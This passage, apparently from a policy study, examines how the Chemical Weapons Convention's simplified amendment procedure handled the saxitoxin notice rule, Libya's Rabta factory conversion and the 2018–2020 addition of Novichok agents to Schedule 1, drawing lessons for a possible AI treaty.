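Twenty-six delegations spoke when the Council met on 12 October, and nearly all supported Libya. The sponsors settled India's and Pakistan's concerns about the draft decision in private talks. The Pakistani representative still told the Americans that he did not believe the change was technical but would go along with it for political reasons.

By the next day only Russia objected. It wanted the Conference to let Libya convert the factory through a separate decision, without changing the Annex. Oñate advised the Council that a Conference decision could not bypass a deadline in the Annex. That advice is hard to reconcile with the 1998 saxitoxin guideline, if the guideline did let states ignore the 30-day notice requirement while it was still in the text. But a temporary practice for a few micrograms of toxin may have seemed too minor to dispute.

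Sudan, speaking for the African states at the sponsors' prompting, raised the possibility of a vote. On 14 October Russia agreed to join the consensus if the Council's decision repeated that members must destroy their weapons factories and may ask for conversion only in exceptional cases. The Council adopted the recommendation that afternoon, 90 days after Libya's submission and on the last day Article XV allowed. Nobody proposed altering the new paragraph itself during the session, according to Scoop's *Wrap-Up of the 38th Session of the OPCW Executive Council* (2004).

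### Waiting for objections

The sponsors then had to get through 90 days without an objection from any member. Javits (2004), the US ambassador to the OPCW, wrote in *Approval of Technical Change to Allow Conversion of Rabta Facility* that he expected the period to begin around 18 October. The US, British, Italian and Tunisian delegations agreed to keep a low profile because they thought promoting the proposal too hard might draw unwanted attention to it. Embassies would get arguments to use only if a government asked questions.

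Germany was the main worry. After the Council adopted the recommendation, Germany warned that it might have to object for procedural reasons, since the Bundestag, its parliament, might not manage to consider the change before the Christmas break. Germany no longer opposed the proposal itself, but an objection would have sent it to the next session of the Conference, probably in late 2005. The sponsors agreed to ask their governments to press Germany, and Libya planned to raise the matter when Chancellor Gerhard Schröder visited Tripoli.

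A parliament's calendar thus nearly caused an objection, although the silence rule was meant to keep small changes out of parliaments and the government had already joined the consensus. The sponsors' discretion also shows a weakness of the rule. Javits's colleagues had noted in July that much of the support for Libya came from sympathy rather than an understanding of the text, and they feared that a serious legal challenge would lead those supporters to ask for more time. These governments' silence was valid consent under Article XV, but poor evidence that they had examined the change.

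Nobody objected, and OPCW announced in January 2005 that the change had been approved and had entered into force. The Council had already approved plans for destroying parts of the Rabta site on 24 November 2004 and the plan for converting it on 14 December, according to OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2005), so Libya could go ahead as soon as the new paragraph took effect. Inspectors would visit during the conversion and for ten years after it.

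### The two timetables

| Stage | Saxitoxin (5 bis) | Factory conversion (72 bis) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem began | 29 April 1997, when the notice rule took effect | 5 February 2004, when Libya joined after the deadline |
| Temporary solution | Council guideline, 9 October 1998 | None |
| Formal proposal | Canada, probably 17 October 1998 or later | Libya, 16 July 2004 |
| Council recommendation | 15 January 1999 | 14 October 2004 |
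| Objection period ended | About mid-April 1999 | About mid-January 2005 |
| Entry into force | 31 October 1999 | January 2005 |
| Recommendation to entry into force | 289 days | About three months |

The difference comes almost entirely from the last stage, the wait before a change takes effect. The conversion change took effect within roughly two weeks of the end of the objection period. With the default wait of 180 days, it would have taken effect in about July 2005. Since no objection sent the proposal to the Conference, the Council must have recommended the shorter wait.

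Not counting preparation, the conversion change took about six months from proposal to entry into force, which is close to the minimum when the Council uses its full 90 days. The sponsors had shown a draft to Western delegations by mid-June, a month before the formal submission, and had already dealt with the most common complaint about it. Saxitoxin users waited much longer, since the Convention had been in force for about 17 months before the seminar met.

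Neither timetable left time for a dispute. The Council used all of its 90 days on the Libyan proposal even though it had broad support, and one German objection could have added most of a year.

### Why these changes passed

Both changes eased a rule. Paragraph 5 bis cut a notice period, and paragraph 72 bis let late-joining states ask to keep factories they would otherwise have had to destroy. Neither required companies to declare anything new, and the extra inspections under 72 bis apply only to states that choose to convert a factory. A government with doubts therefore had little to lose by not objecting. The US delegation listed Russia's lack of a direct stake among the reasons Russia gave way, along with its isolation, the legal advice and the threat of a vote.

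Each change also met a practical need that was easy to explain. Shellfish laboratories needed their standards quickly, and Libya's request combined disarmament with cheap medicines. OPCW (2004) added that the option to convert a factory might encourage the 27 states then outside the Convention to join.

But the retransfer proposal would probably have eased a rule too, and it met a similar need, since antidote research had stopped for lack of labelled toxin. It still failed, so a benefit and a lighter burden were evidently not enough to get a change through the Council.

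The Libyan case counts against the explanation that the retransfer proposal failed because it touched a real restriction, while 5 bis passed because it was administrative. Whether a state must demolish a weapons factory is a more substantial question than how a few micrograms of toxin reach a laboratory, and at least two governments privately doubted that the Libyan change was technical. The change still passed, with a dozen co-sponsors, months of lobbying and legal support from the Secretariat. Two successes and one failure are too few to show how much of this was necessary, but they suggest that members interpret "technical" broadly when they want the result.

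Neither change is much of a precedent for letting inspectors see or measure more, which is the kind of rule an AI treaty would most often need. Such a rule burdens the states and companies under inspection, so those with something to lose would have a reason to object. The members made no change of that kind to the Verification Annex in these years.

They could, however, update some inspection methods without changing the Annex. Inspectors identify chemicals by comparing a sample's spectrum, a kind of chemical fingerprint, with those in an OPCW database. In 1997 the Conference agreed that new spectra would be added after a group of experts had checked them and the Council had approved them. The Council approved additions in December 1998 and April 1999, while the members were waiting for the saxitoxin change.

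Inspection equipment was harder to settle. In November 1998 the Conference failed to agree on a list of new equipment and revised specifications, and sent it back to the Council. The Secretariat held talks with national experts in December and March. China, Cuba, India, Iran and Pakistan then asked for rules on how the OPCW should buy equipment, and in April 1999 the Council postponed the decision again. The list required no change to the treaty and could go straight to a vote, but after five months inspectors still had no approved list.

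## Adding the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, 2018–2020

The changes of 1999 and 2005 relaxed rules in the Verification Annex. In October 2018, three member states proposed tightening controls by adding two families of nerve agents to Schedule 1. Nobody had tried to change the Schedules before, and no earlier proposal under the simplified procedure had met an objection. This case is closer to what an AI agreement would face, because new checks on AI developers would also add burdens that some states might resist.

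### What scientists could confirm before 2018

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is a collective name for several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Russia denies having researched or produced them. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about the Soviet programme by the 1990s but did not try to add the agents to the Schedules, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and alerting potential makers to a new class of nerve agent. The 1993 Schedules therefore left out the agents, although the general-purpose criterion banned their use as weapons from the start.

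The Scientific Advisory Board considered the Novichok agents in 2011, while preparing its report for the 2013 review conference. By then Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme who became a whistleblower, had published an account of the agents, and others had written about them too. But the publications contradicted one another, and few contained experimental data. The Board had no evidence to confirm what the agents were or where they came from, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Alexander Kelle was a policy officer at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019, during much of the later dispute.

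The Board had no better information in early 2018, because it works from published research and whatever governments choose to share, and the governments that knew most had kept quiet. Any member government could have proposed adding the chemicals to Schedule 1 at any time since 1997, but it would have had to explain to all the others how it knew about them.

### Salisbury and the early calls for a change

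On 4 March 2018 attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to the United Kingdom, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The poison also injured two police officers. On 13 March Britain told the Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either because it had used the nerve agent deliberately or because it had lost control of it. Russia called the accusation unfounded and suggested Britain use the Convention's procedure for clarifying doubts between members. Britain asked the OPCW for technical help instead.

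An OPCW team took its own samples, and several independent laboratories found the same chemical that Britain had reported. The OPCW did not call it a Novichok, and Kelle points out that the word does not appear in the Annex on Chemicals or the OPCW's accompanying technical documents either. Members could later agree on which chemicals to list without agreeing on who had invented them.

A second poisoning occurred on 30 June in Amesbury, a few miles away. Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley fell ill after finding a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent, and Sturgess died in July.

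By then several governments had called for a change to the Schedules. At a Council meeting on 4 April, Guatemala asked the Secretariat to say whether the incident might lead members to use Article XV. At a meeting on 18 April, Italy asked that the Secretariat, industry representatives and the Scientific Advisory Board propose the necessary measures, and Russia recommended that the Director-General prepare a draft decision on changes to the Schedules.

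All three were addressing the wrong party, because only a member state can propose a change under Article XV. As a result, none of the article's deadlines started to run. Kelle writes that the governments making these calls did not fully appreciate this rule.

The Director-General asked the Scientific Advisory Board for advice, and on 2 May he invited member states to send it information (OPCW, *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents*, 2018). Russia sent more than 300 pages covering several hundred compounds. The Board delivered its report in early July and recommended that member states consider whether to change the Schedules. The OPCW has not released the report. Costanzi and Koblentz write that the Board reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichok agents, which is one consideration for listing a chemical in Schedule 1.

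### The joint proposal

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States submitted their joint proposal on 16 October 2018, 226 days after the Salisbury attack. It listed two families of Novichok agents, one of which reportedly includes the agent used in Salisbury. Each family had a general description that covered many related chemicals, followed by an example, as in several existing entries.

The Canadian ambassador, Sabine Nölke, said in January 2019 that the sponsors wanted members to declare these chemicals and open the facilities that handle them to inspection, according to Arms Control Today, a magazine on weapons treaties. Britain supported the proposal as a direct response to the attacks because it covered both the chemical the attackers had used and its closest relatives.

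The Director-General circulated his evaluation on 14 December, the 59th day. The Council met on 14 January 2019, the 90th and last day that Article XV allows. OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019) records that the meeting lasted just over two and a half hours, that seven delegations spoke, and that the Council recommended the proposal by consensus. Russia "disassociated itself from the consensus", refusing to endorse the decision but not blocking it.

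Blocking the recommendation would have been difficult anyway, because Russia would have needed 13 other members to join in opposing it or abstain. Russia gave up little by letting the Council proceed, since it could still object afterward without any allies.

At the same meeting, Russia's ambassador complained in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (Shulgin, 2019) that the proposal was too narrow, since it covered two families when the scientific literature described many more. He saw a political motive in the choice, given what the British government had said about Russia. He also objected to the draft decision's emphasis on the OPCW's work for Britain, because he did not think the Convention let the Secretariat take part in national investigations.

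Shulgin's scientific complaint was that the examples were "abstract chemicals" that might not exist. He also said that nobody had answered his questions about the research behind them. The Secretariat had promised to obtain registry numbers, which identify chemicals in the Schedules, for both examples before the change took effect. Shulgin thought it improper to number substances that nobody had shown to be real.

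This argument has some force, because the Schedule 1 criteria include toxicity, and nobody can have tested every member of a large family. But the original Schedules already contained entries covering families of chemicals. If an entry named only the chemicals that someone had tested, a producer could evade it by making a slightly different one.

Shulgin also said the Secretariat had ignored the additional material Russia submitted. The Director-General had sent that material to all members on 7 December, a week before his evaluation, so the dispute was over whether the evaluation took account of it.

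Shulgin's last complaint was that the Council had refused, because of "formalities", to consider the joint proposal together with a rival one from Russia. He was probably referring to the 90-day limit, since the Council's time for the joint proposal ran out on 14 January and the Director-General had until late January to evaluate the Russian one.

### Russia's five-part package

Russia had submitted its rival proposal on 29 November 2018, about six weeks after the joint one. The OPCW did not publish the details. They became public in August 2019, when the US Department of Commerce asked companies how the proposed additions would affect them.

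| Part | Chemicals | In the joint proposal? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some members of one Novichok family | Yes | Inside the broader entry 13 |
| 2 | Some members of the other Novichok family | Yes | Inside the broader entry 14 |
| 3 | One further Novichok agent | No | Entry 15 |
| 4 | Two families of carbamates | No | Entry 16 |
| 5 | Another group that some authors had linked to Novichoks | No | Russia withdrew it in September 2019 |

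Carbamates are not related to Novichoks. The United States researched some carbamates as chemical warfare agents during the Cold War but never turned them into weapons, according to Costanzi and Koblentz. Including them meant the package covered American as well as Soviet military research, which may have been part of its appeal to Russia.

The Secretariat concluded that the chemicals in part 5 did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. The British government agreed, and its representative Nicola Stewart told the Council on 25 February that Britain could not support the package while part 5 remained (Stewart, 2019, *Statement by Nicola Stewart, Deputy Permanent Representative of the United Kingdom*). She did not say which criteria the chemicals failed. She argued that members had agreed on the criteria by consensus, and that companies needed to see them applied correctly and consistently.

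Britain had no substantive objection to the other four parts. But Stewart thought parts 1 and 2 were too narrow, because on their own they would leave many close relatives of the Salisbury agent unlisted. She could not see why the Council had to consider those chemicals twice. She also wanted changes to the introductory paragraphs of the draft decision. She said a consensus on parts 1 to 4 "should be fully achievable" if Russia was willing to explore it.

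Stewart was also concerned about secrecy. Britain had tried to brief other governments on the Salisbury agent without spreading knowledge of it, and she criticised national papers that set out such details without protection. The same concern had kept Western governments from raising the agents in the 1990s. Companies and national authorities can declare a chemical only if they know what it is, so listing it means publishing some information that governments would rather keep private.

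Cost does not seem to have counted against the Russian package. In OPCW's *Opening Remarks of the Director-General* (2019), Fernando Arias told the Council that he expected no significant increase in inspections and that the Secretariat could pay for the extra training out of existing resources. He offered to make the Russian and joint texts consistent with each other if members wanted both. He also regretted that the Council's spirit of consensus had "steadily eroded". FDD (2021), an American advocacy think tank, reports that the OPCW's governing bodies have held more formal votes since 2017 and blames Russia for the change.

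### The vote of 25 February

Russia did not drop part 5, and the Council voted down a Russian draft that recommended adopting the package. The next day the Secretariat notified members that it was treating the result as a recommendation to reject the package, which started the 90-day objection period.

Russia disputed this in its note of 27 March, *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2019). It argued that Article XV requires the Council to recommend either adoption or rejection, and that refusing to recommend one is not the same as recommending the other. Russia therefore held that the Council had made no recommendation, and that the Secretariat had no authority to interpret the vote as a recommendation.

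Article XV gives this argument some support. A recommendation to reject is also a decision of substance, which needs 28 votes. In *UK, US join countries opposing Russia's plan to expand ban* (2019), the Iranian news agency Young Journalists Club reported that 20 members voted against the package and 9 in favour. The agency is a weak source for Council votes, but if its figures are right, the Russian draft fell 19 votes short. If only those 20 members had supported a draft recommending rejection, it would also have failed, by 8 votes.

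The Secretariat's position was more practical. Treating the February vote as a recommendation to reject the Russian package at least gave other members a chance to take it to the Conference. If the vote did not count as a recommendation, as Russia argued, its own package could not have reached the Conference, because by 28 February the Council had run out of time to make a recommendation.

The Conference later avoided the question. It wrote in its decision on the joint proposal that a state had objected to the Council's "recommendation", while its decision on the Russian text referred to the "outcome" of the Council's meeting and to an objection to the contents of the Secretariat's notice.

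### Two objections on one day

On 9 April 2019, five days before the deadline, Russia objected to the joint proposal. On the same day, Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package. CBW Events, which reports on OPCW conferences, records both objections. The two proposals therefore went to the Conference in November as matters of substance.

Russia's Foreign Ministry gave its reasons on 12 April. It called the joint proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view", described one of the chemicals in it as "theoretical", and suggested that members consider the two proposals as a package (Sanders-Zakre, *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*, 2019). Shulgin had made the same arguments in January.

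Neither Kelle nor CBW Events gives Burundi's reasons. Burundi's objection helped Russia by rescuing the Russian package. Russia itself could have objected to the rejection, but two weeks earlier it had declared that there had been no rejection, so objecting would have contradicted that declaration.

The British ambassador to the Netherlands, Peter Wilson, called the Russian objection a "cynical attempt" to undermine the OPCW. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada alarmed by Russia’s objection to banning Novichoks under Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) similarly accused Russia of breaking an international consensus. The statement describes the proposal as a ban in its title and text, but correctly explains at the end that listing would make the chemicals subject to declaration and verification.

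In a statement to the *91st session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the British government said it was disappointed and urged all members to support the joint proposal in November. But the wait gave the two sides several months to negotiate.

### Negotiation and adoption

On 30 April 2019 Russia proposed talks with the three sponsors to merge the two proposals into a compromise text. The sponsors refused to merge them and insisted that the Conference decide on each separately. The four governments kept consulting through the summer, and the Secretariat took part.

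On 24 September Russia submitted a modified proposal without part 5. Costanzi and Koblentz think Russia had recognised by then that other members would not support that part, given the Secretariat's assessment and the sponsors' refusal to merge the texts. Three days later Russia sent the OPCW a consolidated list of chemicals, so it apparently still hoped for a single text.

The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. Kelle writes that the chair approved them with one stroke of the gavel. Each side could claim that it had got its way, because the sponsors had two separate decisions and the members had considered and approved the proposals together, as Russia wanted. In December the Secretariat combined the two texts into one list, much as Arias had offered to do in February.

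Another advantage of separate decisions was that the two sides did not have to agree on why the change was necessary. The introductory paragraphs of OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the decision on the joint proposal, refer to the Salisbury and Amesbury poisonings and to the OPCW's laboratory results. Those of OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the decision on the Russian proposal, mention neither and refer only to "existing risks and threats". Russia had complained in January about references to the OPCW's work in Britain, but in November it let a decision containing them pass.

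Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* (2019), writes that Russia dropped its opposition in exchange for the additional chemicals it wanted, once other states had accepted them. Costanzi and Koblentz call the result a victory for diplomacy while members were deeply divided over Syria and Salisbury. Kelle is more reserved, calling it "a temporary island of cooperation".

### Six hundred days

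The Director-General notified members of the decisions on 10 December 2019. Under the Convention, the changes took effect 180 days after that notice, and OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives the date as 7 June 2020. Kelle gives 20 June in one passage, which doesn't match the 180-day rule.

The table compares the joint proposal's progress with the standard timetable, assuming that nobody had objected and that the Council had still used its full 90 days.

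| Stage | Dates | Actual days | Days without an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to Council recommendation | 16 October 2018 to 14 January 2019 | 90 | 90 |
| Objection period | 14 January to 9 April 2019 | 85 | 90 |
| Objection to Conference decision | 9 April to 27 November 2019 | 232 | 0 |
| Decision to Director-General's notice | 27 November to 10 December 2019 | 13 | 0 |
| Notice to entry into force | 10 December 2019 to 7 June 2020 | 180 | 180 |
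| Total | | 600 | 360 |

Without an objection, the two families would have joined Schedule 1 on about 11 October 2019. The objection delayed this by 240 days, almost all of them spent waiting for the Conference's next annual session.

The sponsors took 226 days after the Salisbury attack to submit a proposal, almost as long as the objection later delayed it. They spent part of that time waiting for the Scientific Advisory Board's report, which came in July. The whole process, from the attack to the entry into force, took 826 days, or about two years and three months.

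The members also kept the default wait of 180 days before the change took effect. The Conference could have shortened it, as the members did in 2005 for Libya's factory. But an addition to Schedule 1 affects any member whose laboratories handle the chemicals, and governments may need time to change their laws and prepare declarations. A 30-day wait would have brought the change into force on 9 January 2020, probably before some members were ready.

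The extra months could have affected what Russia had to declare. Former Soviet scientists say they developed Novichoks at a research centre in Shikhany, in southern Russia. In April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, Russia announced it would demolish the centre. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that members do not have to declare facilities they dismantled before the new entries took effect. If demolition finished between October 2019 and June 2020, Russia's objection would have meant it did not have to declare the centre. Nothing in their account suggests that this was the purpose, and Russia had announced the demolition a year before it objected.

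### Did the objection widen the list?

The final list is longer than the one Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed. The two families in their joint proposal became entries 13 and 14. Parts 1 and 2 of Russia's proposal fell within those entries and contributed only some named examples. Parts 3 and 4 added one more Novichok agent and two families of carbamates, none of which were in the joint proposal.

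The Russian objection may explain this, since both proposals reached the Conference together and each side had something the other wanted. If the sponsors had blocked the Russian proposal, Russia could have refused to join the consensus on theirs and forced a vote, in which the sponsors would have needed the support of two thirds of the states voting. Kimball's account fits this explanation.

The timing suggests otherwise. Russia had put forward the extra chemicals in November 2018, more than four months before it objected, and Britain had offered to accept them in February. If Russia had withdrawn part 5 then, as it did seven months later, the Council could have recommended the other four parts on 25 February 2019. If no state had objected, they would have entered into force after the default wait, on about 22 November 2019. Both sets of chemicals would have been on Schedule 1 at least six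 months earlier.

After the Council rejected the package, reviving parts 3 and 4 required a further step, which Burundi's objection provided. Russia could still have taken a quicker route by submitting the four parts as a new proposal. If it had done so on 1 March 2019 and nobody had objected, the change would have taken effect in late February 2020.

Despite Russia's objection, the Conference adopted the joint proposal unchanged, including the examples that Russia had called abstract and theoretical. Those examples had registry numbers by December 2019. Russia accepted in November what it had called "clearly substandard" in April, so the science seems unlikely to have been its main reason for objecting. Its desire for equal treatment of its own proposal and the dispute over Salisbury explain its conduct better.

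An objection can still be useful in other cases. It lets members who dislike a Council recommendation make their case to the whole membership, and in 2019 it gave the Conference a chance to correct a rejection that was largely about one of the proposal's five parts. But the list is longer mostly because Russia proposed more chemicals and then dropped the part that others would not accept, and it could have done both in the Council.

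Costanzi and Koblentz welcomed the new entries but thought members should go further. Entry 15 covers a single chemical, and a producer could avoid it by making a close relative, so they recommended listing the whole family. They also wanted members to add another Novichok family that both proposals had left out, and to survey the carbamates that entry 16 does not cover.

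## Checking the new list after it took effect, 2020–2026

The nerve agents that the Conference had agreed to add the previous November became Schedule 1 chemicals on 7 June 2020. From then on, members had to declare their work with them and admit inspectors. But the Convention set no deadline for the first declarations, and inspectors needed reference data before they could recognise the new chemicals in a sample. The Secretariat settled the question of the deadline within 48 days of the Conference's decision, but the Council was still approving reference data in March 2022.

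### Declaring a newly listed chemical

The declaration deadlines in Part VI of the Verification Annex suit a state joining the Convention, but not a laboratory that was already working lawfully with a chemical when members added that chemical to Schedule 1. A state must declare its existing Schedule 1 facilities within 30 days of joining, and any new facility at least 180 days before it starts operating. For the founding members, the 30 days ran out in May 1997, and a state cannot give 180 days' notice of work that has already begun.

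In its *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (14 January 2020), the OPCW Secretariat acknowledged that the Convention has no explicit declaration requirements for the period after a change to the Schedules, so it reasoned that the existing rules for Schedule 1 chemicals applied to the newly added ones. Where those rules had no suitable deadline, it used the next annual declaration instead.

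Members must declare their planned Schedule 1 work for each year at least 90 days before the year begins, so the declaration for 2021 was due by 2 October 2020. A state that planned to continue working with a newly listed agent in 2021 had to include that work. The Secretariat concluded that the state also had to declare the laboratory by the same date, 117 days after the change took effect.

The Secretariat described four situations.

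| Situation on 7 June 2020 | What the state had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A. Declared facility, already working with the new chemicals | Update the facility's declaration if its location, equipment or technical description had changed | 2 October 2020 |
| B. Undeclared facility, already working with them | Declare the facility, then agree inspection arrangements with the OPCW as soon as possible | 2 October 2020 |
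| C. Declared facility, planning to start | Update the declaration if the facility had to change | 180 days before the change |
| D. New facility, planning to start | Declare the facility and agree inspection arrangements before work began | 180 days before work began |

Situation A needed the most generous reading of the rules. Part VI requires a state to give 180 days' notice before it changes a declared facility, which, applied strictly, would have stopped work at the laboratory for six months. The Secretariat wrote that it would be satisfied with a notice by 2 October while the work continued. It cannot waive a treaty rule, so this was in effect a promise about how inspectors would treat a late notice.

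The consequences of not declaring also took effect gradually. States did not have to revise the plans they had already submitted for 2020, and their reports on that year's actual work were not due until 31 March 2021. Until then, inspectors who found the new agents would only note them for future monitoring. After that date, they would record an omission as an "issue requiring further attention" and keep the file open until the state declared the work. A state that used a new agent only in 2020 could therefore wait almost ten months to report this to the OPCW. The rules on transfers were stricter and applied from the first day.

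This was a sensible compromise, and laboratories had nearly five months to prepare for it. In 1993 the negotiators had given states a way to extend the list and rules for declaring what was on it, but no rule for the transition.

The new list probably affected few governments. Kelle could not establish how many, but he inferred that some were affected because the OPCW later added several of the new chemicals to its handbook and database. At the end of 2024, there were 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 states. According to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 24 states also declared planned Schedule 1 work for 2026, and three of them did so after the deadline. The published figures do not show which chemicals the facilities use.

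National law could lag further behind. The changes came into force for Canada, one of the three sponsors, on 5 February 2021, eight months after the OPCW's date, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023).

### Reference data for the new agents

Inspectors analyse samples on site with a gas chromatograph, which measures how long a chemical takes to pass through a narrow tube, and a mass spectrometer, which breaks up its molecules and measures the fragments. They compare the results with the OPCW Central Analytical Database, so they cannot match a chemical that is missing from it, even if it is on Schedule 1.

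The Scientific Advisory Board had recommended in July 2018 that such data be made available for the new types of nerve agent. One of the few published measurements dated from 2016, when scientists at an OPCW designated laboratory reported the mass spectrum of a chemical they called a Novichok, but Kelle writes that nobody could independently verify the claim.

On 9 March 2021 and 8 March 2022, after checks by the OPCW's expert Validation Group, the Council approved lists that included the new agents, according to Kelle. The approvals came 275 and 639 days after the agents joined Schedule 1. Laboratories waited about 32 months from the Board's recommendation for the first data.

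Part of the delay came from the Council's meeting schedule. The Validation Group met on 16 September 2020 and 22 September 2021, and the OPCW issued the reports in December 2020 and November 2021. The Council holds its regular sessions in March, July and October, so it could not take up either report until the following March. It gave its approval 174 days after the first Validation Group meeting and 167 days after the second. Libya's factory change took about as long from proposal to entry into force, including a 90-day objection period that is not required for reference data.

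Article XV sets a deadline for every step of listing a chemical but none for supplying the data that inspectors need to recognise it. The change took effect 180 days after the Director-General's notice, and the members could have used that time to prepare the data. The pandemic may have made this harder. The OPCW carried out 82 industrial inspections in 2020, down from 241 in 2019.

The late data probably did little harm to routine inspections, because inspectors seldom took samples. According to OPCW figures, they sampled at 9 to 11 industrial sites a year from 2015 to 2018, none in 2021 or 2022, one in 2023 and six in 2024. From 2021 to 2024, 7 of 636 industrial inspections included sampling. The delay could have mattered more in an investigation of alleged use, where chemical analysis is often the main evidence. Even there, the designated laboratories can identify a substance that is not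 in the database, as they did in the summer of 2020.

### The poisoning of Alexei Navalny

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect. Germany, where doctors were treating him, asked the OPCW for technical assistance. Analysis of his samples revealed a nerve agent that combined features of entries 14 and 15 but fell under no entry in the Schedules.

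Entry 14 covers a large family of chemicals, while entry 15 covers only one. A chemical that combines parts of the structures in each entry can therefore fall outside both. Costanzi and Koblentz recommended widening entry 15 to close this kind of gap.

The general-purpose criterion nevertheless made the agent illegal as a weapon, so the attack was as clear a case of chemical weapons use as the one in Salisbury. Listing the agent would have changed the evidence inspectors needed. A state that secretly makes a Schedule 1 chemical breaches the convention simply by failing to declare it. For an unlisted chemical, inspectors would have to show that the state had no permitted purpose for it or held more than a permitted purpose could justify.

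Neither rule resolved the case. Russia proposed that the OPCW send a team to help clarify what had happened. The Director-General repeatedly confirmed that a team was ready, but the visit never took place. On 5 October 2021 the United Kingdom and 44 other members used the Convention's clarification procedure to ask Russia four questions. Russia replied two days later with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's view, did not address the questions, and it accused four European governments of misusing the Convention.

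At the Conference that November, 55 members repeated the request. They could also have asked for a challenge inspection, but had not done so when Kelle wrote in 2022. He doubted that an inspection could establish who had used the agent, and he expected it to deepen the divisions between members. A longer Schedule 1 would not have solved this problem, because the suspected state refused to cooperate and other members were reluctant to press it.

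### How far a list can reach

Kelle concludes from the Navalny case that no list of chemical weapons can be complete. He still considers the Schedules useful for verification but thinks members rely on them too much when they put a general ban into practice.

One way to extend a list is to describe whole families of chemicals, as the joint proposal of October 2018 did. Kelle calculates that each description covers about 300 billion chemicals, and that adding rings and salts removes any limit. Each description leaves four positions in the molecule where a chain of carbon atoms can vary. There are 879 possible chains of one to ten atoms, not counting ring-shaped ones. Two of the positions can also hold a single hydrogen atom, so each has 880 options. The other two are interchangeable, so they give 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 different pairs. The total is 880 × 880 × 386,760.

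A family this large is hard to evade, but it is also hard to use because the database can cover only a tiny fraction of its chemicals. The database held mass spectra for 4,647 chemicals at the end of 2020 and 4,711 at the end of 2024. Critics of the joint proposal also argued that some of the chemicals it covered might not be very toxic.

A chemist can compare a molecule with the description and decide whether it belongs to the family. Kelle points out that many of the people who apply the Schedules are not chemists and tend to prefer lists of names. In May 2020 the OPCW added a list with annotated chemical structures to its guidance, according to Costanzi Research, the website of the chemist Stefano Costanzi. Software can also do the comparison, but Kelle notes that it is not yet simple enough for non-chemists to use routinely, and that members have not settled how to evaluate and accept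 it.

The old Schedules already covered some Novichok agents by accident. A broad entry in Schedule 2, meant for chemicals used to make other agents, included part of one of the two Novichok families, so moving those chemicals to Schedule 1 mainly tightened the rules on them. The second family, which includes the agent used in Salisbury, had not been on any Schedule.

Costanzi proposes extending the list to address its weaknesses. Besides adding the missing families, he recommends on his site a thorough study of the main precursors of Novichok agents to see whether any should be added too. Listing precursors would help because a plant that makes one is easier to find than a laboratory that makes a few grams of the final agent. It would also cover more companies, and some of the precursors may have ordinary industrial uses.

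Kelle would put more weight on the general-purpose criterion. He proposed that members reaffirm it at their review conference in May 2023 and make clear that it also covers uses outside warfare between states, such as assassinations. He compared this to the decision by OPCW members, after the attacks of September 2001, to set up a working group on terrorism, a subject the Convention does not mention.

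Reaffirming the criterion would make it harder for a government to claim that an unlisted poison is legal, but it would not give inspectors anything new to check. A longer list would give them more declarations to check, though it would always lag behind chemists trying to avoid it. Members can do both, and only the change to the list has to go through Article XV.

### Rules that change without Article XV

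Members or the Secretariat can revise the declaration guidance, the reference data and some other rules without changing the annexes. The table lists the known examples and how long each took.

| Rule | Who decides | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to apply the declaration rules | Secretariat | Guidance of January 2020 | 48 days after the Conference's decision |
| Which plants to inspect | Secretariat, within guidelines from the members | Method described in a 2014 note and still in use in 2024 | Not published |
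| Temporary exceptions | Council | Saxitoxin guideline of 1998 | 15 days after the scientific seminar |
| Reference data | Council, after experts check the data | Approvals of 2021 and 2022 | 174 and 167 days after the experts met |
| Inspection equipment | Conference | Revised list of 1998 | Unsettled after five months |
| How often and how intensively to inspect Schedule 1 facilities | Conference | Guidelines of November 2012 | Adopted over 15 years after the Convention took effect |

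The Secretariat can act quickly because it does not need a vote, and its notes can have large practical effects. The 2014 note concerns sites that have both Schedule 3 production and unlisted chemicals. If inspectors have already visited such a site under one of these categories, the Secretariat counts it as inspected under both, so the random selection should pick it less often. The Secretariat used this method to choose the sites for 147 of the 200 industrial inspections in 2024.

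These rules have to stay within the annexes, however. In 2020 the Secretariat could decide how to treat a late declaration, but it could not have lowered the amount of a chemical that a plant may handle before having to declare it. In 2024 members discussed an "increase in notification days" in their informal talks on industrial inspections. If this referred to the warning that companies receive before a visit, members could probably agree to lengthen it without Article XV, because the Verification Annex only sets a minimum. Shortening it below that minimum would require a change to the Annex, so this rule is easier to relax informally than to tighten.

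The Conference has also created new kinds of investigation that the Convention does not describe. After a June 2018 decision, the OPCW set up the Investigation and Identification Team to establish who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Inspectors had previously reported whether chemical weapons had been used but not by whom, so this was a larger step than any change to the annexes so far. Kelle cites it and other missions that began in Syria as evidence that the Convention is flexible enough without amendment.

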